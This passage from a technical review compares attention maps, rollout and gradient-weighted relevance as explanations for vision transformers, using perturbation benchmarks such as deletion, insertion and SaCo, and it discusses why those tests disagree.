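| Map | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) | Pixels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84% |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54% |
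| Gradient-weighted relevance, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 78.32% |
| Gradient-weighted relevance, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 64.44% |
| LRP alone | 41.94 | 43.49 | 51.09% |

Raw attention did worse than rollout and relevance but better than plain LRP and Grad-CAM, a gradient method designed for convolutional networks. Rollout came within about one point of the new method when the least important pixels were removed first, so it was good at finding unimportant pixels but less good at finding the most important ones.

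Most of the improvement over raw attention did not require more layers. Weighting the last layer's attention by gradient and relevance lowered the positive area from 23.99 to 18.01, and including the other layers lowered it only to 17.03. The raw attention weights therefore seem to be a large part of the problem, not just the use of a single layer. Chefer and colleagues' map can adapt to the category, so its advantage over rollout grew when they used the correct category instead of the predicted one (positive area 16.04, negative area 55.04).

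### Asking where more attention would help

A simpler gradient map does almost as well. Vilas and colleagues applied the final classifier's weights to the class token after each layer and calculated the cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}^\ell$ for the category of interest, which is low if that category gets a high probability. A patch's importance in one head is then the rate at which the loss would fall if the class token gave that patch more attention:

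$$g_i^{\ell,h} = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}^{\ell}}{\partial a_i^{\ell,h}}$$

Like the gradients measured in BERT, this derivative depends on the patch's value vector, which raw attention leaves out. It doesn't include the attention weight, so a patch that gets almost no attention from the class token can still score highly. Vilas and colleagues point out that comparing $g$ with the attention weights can show which useful patches get little weight from a head. Summing over layers and heads gives one map for the whole model.

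They tested this map on ViT-B/32 by removing whole tokens. When they removed the most important tokens first, the area was 41.28%, compared with 39.29% for the method of Chefer and colleagues. When they removed the least important first, it was 83.63%, compared with 84.54%. Both results slightly favour the older method. The new map significantly beat a random order in both directions, and removing up to 60% of the least important tokens left accuracy unchanged or raised it.

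Vilas and colleagues' linear-probe scores for each token failed this test, so the information a probe can decode from a patch is not a reliable guide to the patch's importance either.

### Where raw attention stands in newer benchmarks

*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) criticizes tests that remove patches cumulatively. These tests remove the lowest-ranked tenth of an image only after removing the other nine tenths, so they can't directly compare the two ends of the ranking. Wu, Kang and colleagues instead divided the pixels into ten equal groups by rank and removed one group at a time, restoring it before removing the next.

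If $s_i$ is the total map value of group $i$ and $\Delta_i$ the loss of confidence when it is missing, every pair of groups with $s_i \ge s_j$ contributes

$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} s_i - s_j & \text{if } \Delta_i \ge \Delta_j\\ -(s_i - s_j) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}|w_{ij}|}$$

The score $F$, called SaCo, runs from −1 to 1, and a random map scores 0 on average. A pair in the wrong order lowers the score more when the map gives its two groups very different weights. In the five-patch example, with each patch as a group, the weight differences add up to 0.46 for pairs in the right order and 0.90 for pairs in the wrong order, so the attention map scores $(0.46-0.90)/1.36$, or −0.32. Most of the penalty comes from the high weight on the sky.

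Real attention maps do better than that. Averaged over ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B on ImageNet, Wu and colleagues measured these scores:

| Attention map | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.1835 | 0.3783 |
| All layers combined | 0.2453 | 0.4558 |

Raw attention has a positive score, slightly above those of integrated gradients (0.1647) and Grad-CAM (0.1142), neither of which normally uses the attention weights directly. Adding gradients to the last layer raises the score by about 106%, while combining layers without gradients raises it by about a third. This agrees with the older result that weighting a single layer properly closes most of the gap.

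The scores depend on how finely the test divides the image. With five groups, raw attention rose to 0.3200, just ahead of ATTCAT, a gradient-based method (0.3178). With ten groups, ATTCAT scored about twice as high as raw attention. With twenty, raw attention fell to 0.1411. Raw attention therefore separates broad regions better than it ranks patches within them.

By 2026, most of these comparisons no longer included raw attention, and those with an attention baseline used rollout. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes the 196 patches of an ImageNet image one by one and subtracts the positive area from the negative area. A random order scores about zero. Rollout scored 0.2685, LRP 0.3404 and the paper's own method, BiCAM, 0.3824. The gap was much wider on a two-category task made from VOC images, where rollout scored 0.1481 and BiCAM 0.4626.

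In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. On ViT-B/16, the brightest point of the rollout map fell inside the box around the object in 64% of images, barely above the 61% for a random point. Grad-CAM reached 93% and a newer form of relevance propagation reached 83%. Rollout was the most stable method when the image changed slightly, but this is weak evidence in its favor, because a map that looked the same for every image would also be perfectly stable.

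*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) left out both raw attention and rollout. Its baselines on ViT-B/16 included TIS, which measures the effect of removing sets of tokens, and two gradient methods built on attention, LeGrad and Transition Attention. TIS did better than both, with a positive area of 0.173 against about 0.20 and a negative area of 0.722 against about 0.65 to 0.67. Methods that observe the effect of removal therefore now have an advantage even over good gradient maps, but TIS was much slower, taking over a second per image compared with 0.006 seconds for LeGrad.

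### Why attention and removal disagree

One cause is that raw attention ignores the value vectors. Gandelsman and colleagues' contribution maps for CLIP, which include these vectors, matched object outlines better than raw attention did. The gains from gradients in supervised ViTs also support this explanation, because those gradients depend on the values.

Attention maps and perturbation tests also disagree because they measure a patch's importance at different stages. A last-layer attention weight applies to a token that has exchanged information with all the others many times, whereas a perturbation test deletes pixels before any exchange. If the token for a patch of grass has collected information about a dog, the class token may attend to it and gain useful content. Yet blanking the grass in the input barely affects the prediction, because the dog's own patches can still inform the other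 tokens.

Rollout tries to account for this exchange, but it makes a rough assumption about the skip connection. Nishankar and colleagues use a common version that weights attention and the skip connection equally in every layer. After 12 layers, the part of a patch's original content that travelled only through skip connections has a weight of $(1/2)^{12}$, or 1/4,096. In a real network the balance varies by layer, token and model. Lappe and Giese found that the skip connection dominates the last layer of the giant DINOv2 model, so an equal split there would greatly overstate the role of attention. These errors multiply across layers, which may help explain why the brightest point of a rollout map lands on the object barely more often than chance.

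An attention map from a single layer can mislead, because the class token attends to different patches at different depths. *HERO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that in CLIP ViT-L the class-token maps of layers 1 to 12 resemble one another, as do those of layers 13 to 24, but the two groups differ sharply. The class token's attention is diffuse at first, then falls mainly on the objects through the early and middle layers. Just past the midpoint, it concentrates on a few background tokens and stays there almost to the end. These are probably high-norm artifact tokens, which hold little of the local content at their positions, so deleting the pixels under them should have little effect on the model's output.

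The last four attention layers write most of the image content directly into CLIP's class token, so although a map from layer 6 looks right, it shows attention that has little direct effect on the output. The late map comes from layers that do have a large direct effect, but it is brightest at tokens whose contribution may be nearly constant.

Averaging attention maps over heads can hide the useful heads. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) disabled heads one at a time and found that some attend to the object while others always attend to the same relative position, such as the patch itself, whatever the image shows. Suppose one head gives the sky 0.9 and the snout 0.1 but doesn't affect the score, and another gives the sky 0.2 and the snout 0.8 and determines the prediction. The average map gives the sky 0.55 and the snout 0.45. Weighting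 each head by its gradient would remove the first head from the map. Li, Wang and colleagues also saw signs of self-repair, since disabling a head can change its layer's output a lot but barely change the final probabilities.

When patches are redundant, an attention map and an ablation test can disagree even though both are correct. A map that highlights both ears can accurately show what contributed to the prediction, even if the prediction would stay the same with either one alone removed. ViT-B/32's accuracy held up after 60% of the tokens were removed, so many patches must be dispensable in this sense, even if the class token attends to them.

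### Where the maps do agree with the tests

The strongest evidence for raw attention comes from the original DINO model. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (*A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, 2026) ran an insertion test modelled on eye movements. They took the last layer's class-token attention, kept the highest weight across heads at each position, and revealed a square of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 patches around the peak. They then suppressed that area of the map, revealed the patches around the next peak, and continued for ten steps, classifying the image from the visible patches at each step.

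Accuracy rose much faster with attention-guided squares than with randomly placed ones, even though the attention-guided squares overlapped more and so revealed fewer patches. Revealing less than half of the pixels recovered most of the original accuracy. On a subset of 10,000 images, accuracy was around 5 percentage points higher when squares were chosen using the attention maps than when they were chosen using two models designed to predict human gaze. Maps from the first layer did worse than random choice, maps from the second did better, and results improved sharply after the third.

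Dallain and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 a single 48-pixel square, 2.1% of the image, to check whether the chosen regions were informative only for DINO. Squares chosen by DINO's attention gave the highest accuracy, ahead of those chosen by the gaze models and a square at the centre. This supports using the maps to find informative regions, but it is weaker evidence about what DINO relies on, because a region can be informative to any competent classifier. The study shows that attention picks informative regions better than chance or human-like gaze, but it has no gradient-based map for comparison, so it doesn't show how much better a ranking could be.

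Dallain and colleagues cite similar evidence from Naseer and colleagues, who found that accuracy stays nearly unchanged when they mask up to half of the patches with the least attention. This fits the older ImageNet results, where attention-based maps were relatively good at identifying what the model can do without. Several token-pruning methods rely on this ability when they drop or merge the patches that the class token attends to least, and they can work even if the attention map ranks the remaining patches in the wrong order.

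The choice of layer also affects pruning. The *HERO* experiments gave the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B only a tenth of the image tokens, selected by class-token attention in either layers 4 to 8 or layers 12 to 23 of its CLIP encoder. GPT-4o scored the resulting captions from 1 to 5. Captions scored 3.6 for the correctness of the objects they mentioned when tokens were selected by early-layer attention, and 1.9 when they were selected by late-layer attention. Late-layer selection did better on global descriptions and broad questions. Tokens with high late-layer attention are therefore useful to the language model mainly for their information about the whole image, rather than about the patches at their positions.

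Small DINOv2 models are another favourable case for attention maps, because Lappe and Giese found that the patches alone nearly reproduced the last layer's attention output. The attention weights may still rank the patches wrongly.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a stronger result for rollout, whose deletion area on a very small ViT was less than half that of other explanation methods on two convolutional networks. But this comparison changes both the model and the explanation method. If the small ViT loses confidence more easily when any pixels are removed, its deletion area will be lower even with a mediocre map.

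### What goes wrong in the tests

A model that has never seen an image with large holes may fail because of the holes, whichever patches were removed. Hase and colleagues raised this objection for language models, and Wu and colleagues' curves for one photograph of a bird illustrate it in a ViT-B. Removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by gradient-weighted relevance, raw attention or random values. The curves were flat after that, so all three maps scored high on the cumulative test.

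Over whole datasets, random values sometimes beat established methods, including gradient-weighted relevance, on the cumulative measures. One likely reason is that random removal damages every patch. Wu and colleagues describe their random map as assigning a value to every pixel, so removing a tenth of the pixels would take about 26 of the 256 pixels from each patch. Removing pixels in the order given by a patch-based map deletes whole patches and leaves the others intact. Vilas and colleagues used a fairer control, randomizing the order of whole tokens, and the maps beat it.

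The ranking of methods can also depend on whether a test removes the most or the least important pixels first. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, integrated gradients ranked first on three measures that remove the most important pixels first, but last on the one that starts with the least important. A paper that reports only one order can therefore favour its preferred method, even unintentionally.

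Results also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares nine ways of filling them, using 6,000 explanations of a ViT with 16-pixel patches. The deletion ranking of explanation methods changed so much with the fill that the paper describes it as unreliable. The insertion ranking was somewhat more stable, though less so than on a ResNet-50. Schinagl and colleagues average their results over black, mean-coloured and blurred fills, which reduces the dependence on any one fill, but they acknowledge that the results are still sensitive to the choice.

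They also trained their own method to optimize deletion and insertion directly. With a few refinement steps per image, it had the best positive and negative areas of all the methods on ViT-B/16 (0.149 and 0.738). They warn that training on single pixels could teach the method to exploit weaknesses of the model with fine patterns, so they ranked larger regions and varied the grid. The warning applies to the tests in general, since the area under the curve doesn't show whether a set of pixels has a large effect because it carries the evidence for "dog" or because its removal happens to confuse the network.

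Insertion curves are hard to compare between models because a model that is more confident on intact images starts with a higher curve. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examines relevance maps of ViTs with most of their weights pruned. With distillation, the maps' advantage over random ones in the insertion test grew by 0.05 at 70% sparsity and 0.03 at 90%. When the insertion score was divided by the model's confidence on the intact image, it fell below the unpruned model's score. The same maps can therefore look better or worse after pruning depending on how the curve is scaled.

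Experiments on transformers can also remove a patch in two ways, by blanking its pixels or by dropping its token. A blanked patch still enters the network with its position embedding, receives attention and contributes a value. Artifact tokens usually form in uniform patches, and a blanked patch is perfectly uniform, so blanking may create new places for them. A dropped token contributes nothing, and although the model then receives a shorter sequence than in training, every remaining patch token comes from real image content.

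Blanking patches and dropping them could easily produce different rankings. Suppose the sky in the five-patch example contains an artifact that the network needs as a constant. After the sky is blanked, the network can still use that patch for the artifact, so the prediction doesn't change and the sky looks irrelevant. Dropping the sky forces the network to use another patch, perhaps one on the dog, which could change the prediction and make the sky look important.

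Judging by published scores, removing tokens may be milder than masking pixels. Gradient-weighted relevance had areas under the curve of 17.03 and 54.16 when Chefer and colleagues masked pixels in ViT-B/16, but 39.29 and 84.54 when Vilas and colleagues removed tokens in ViT-B/32. The models, images and calculation details also differ, so the removal method may account for only part of the gap. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), Chefer and colleagues also removed tokens from two models that combine images and text. Accuracy held up well even with more than 80% of the image tokens removed, but those models could still use the text, which a plain ViT cannot do.

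As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have directly compared blanking and dropping patches using the same maps and the same ViT. Running both tests on a model with registers and on one without would be useful, because registers let the artifacts form outside the image patches. If the two rankings agreed only in the model with registers, the blank patches themselves would be the likely cause of the disagreement in the other model.
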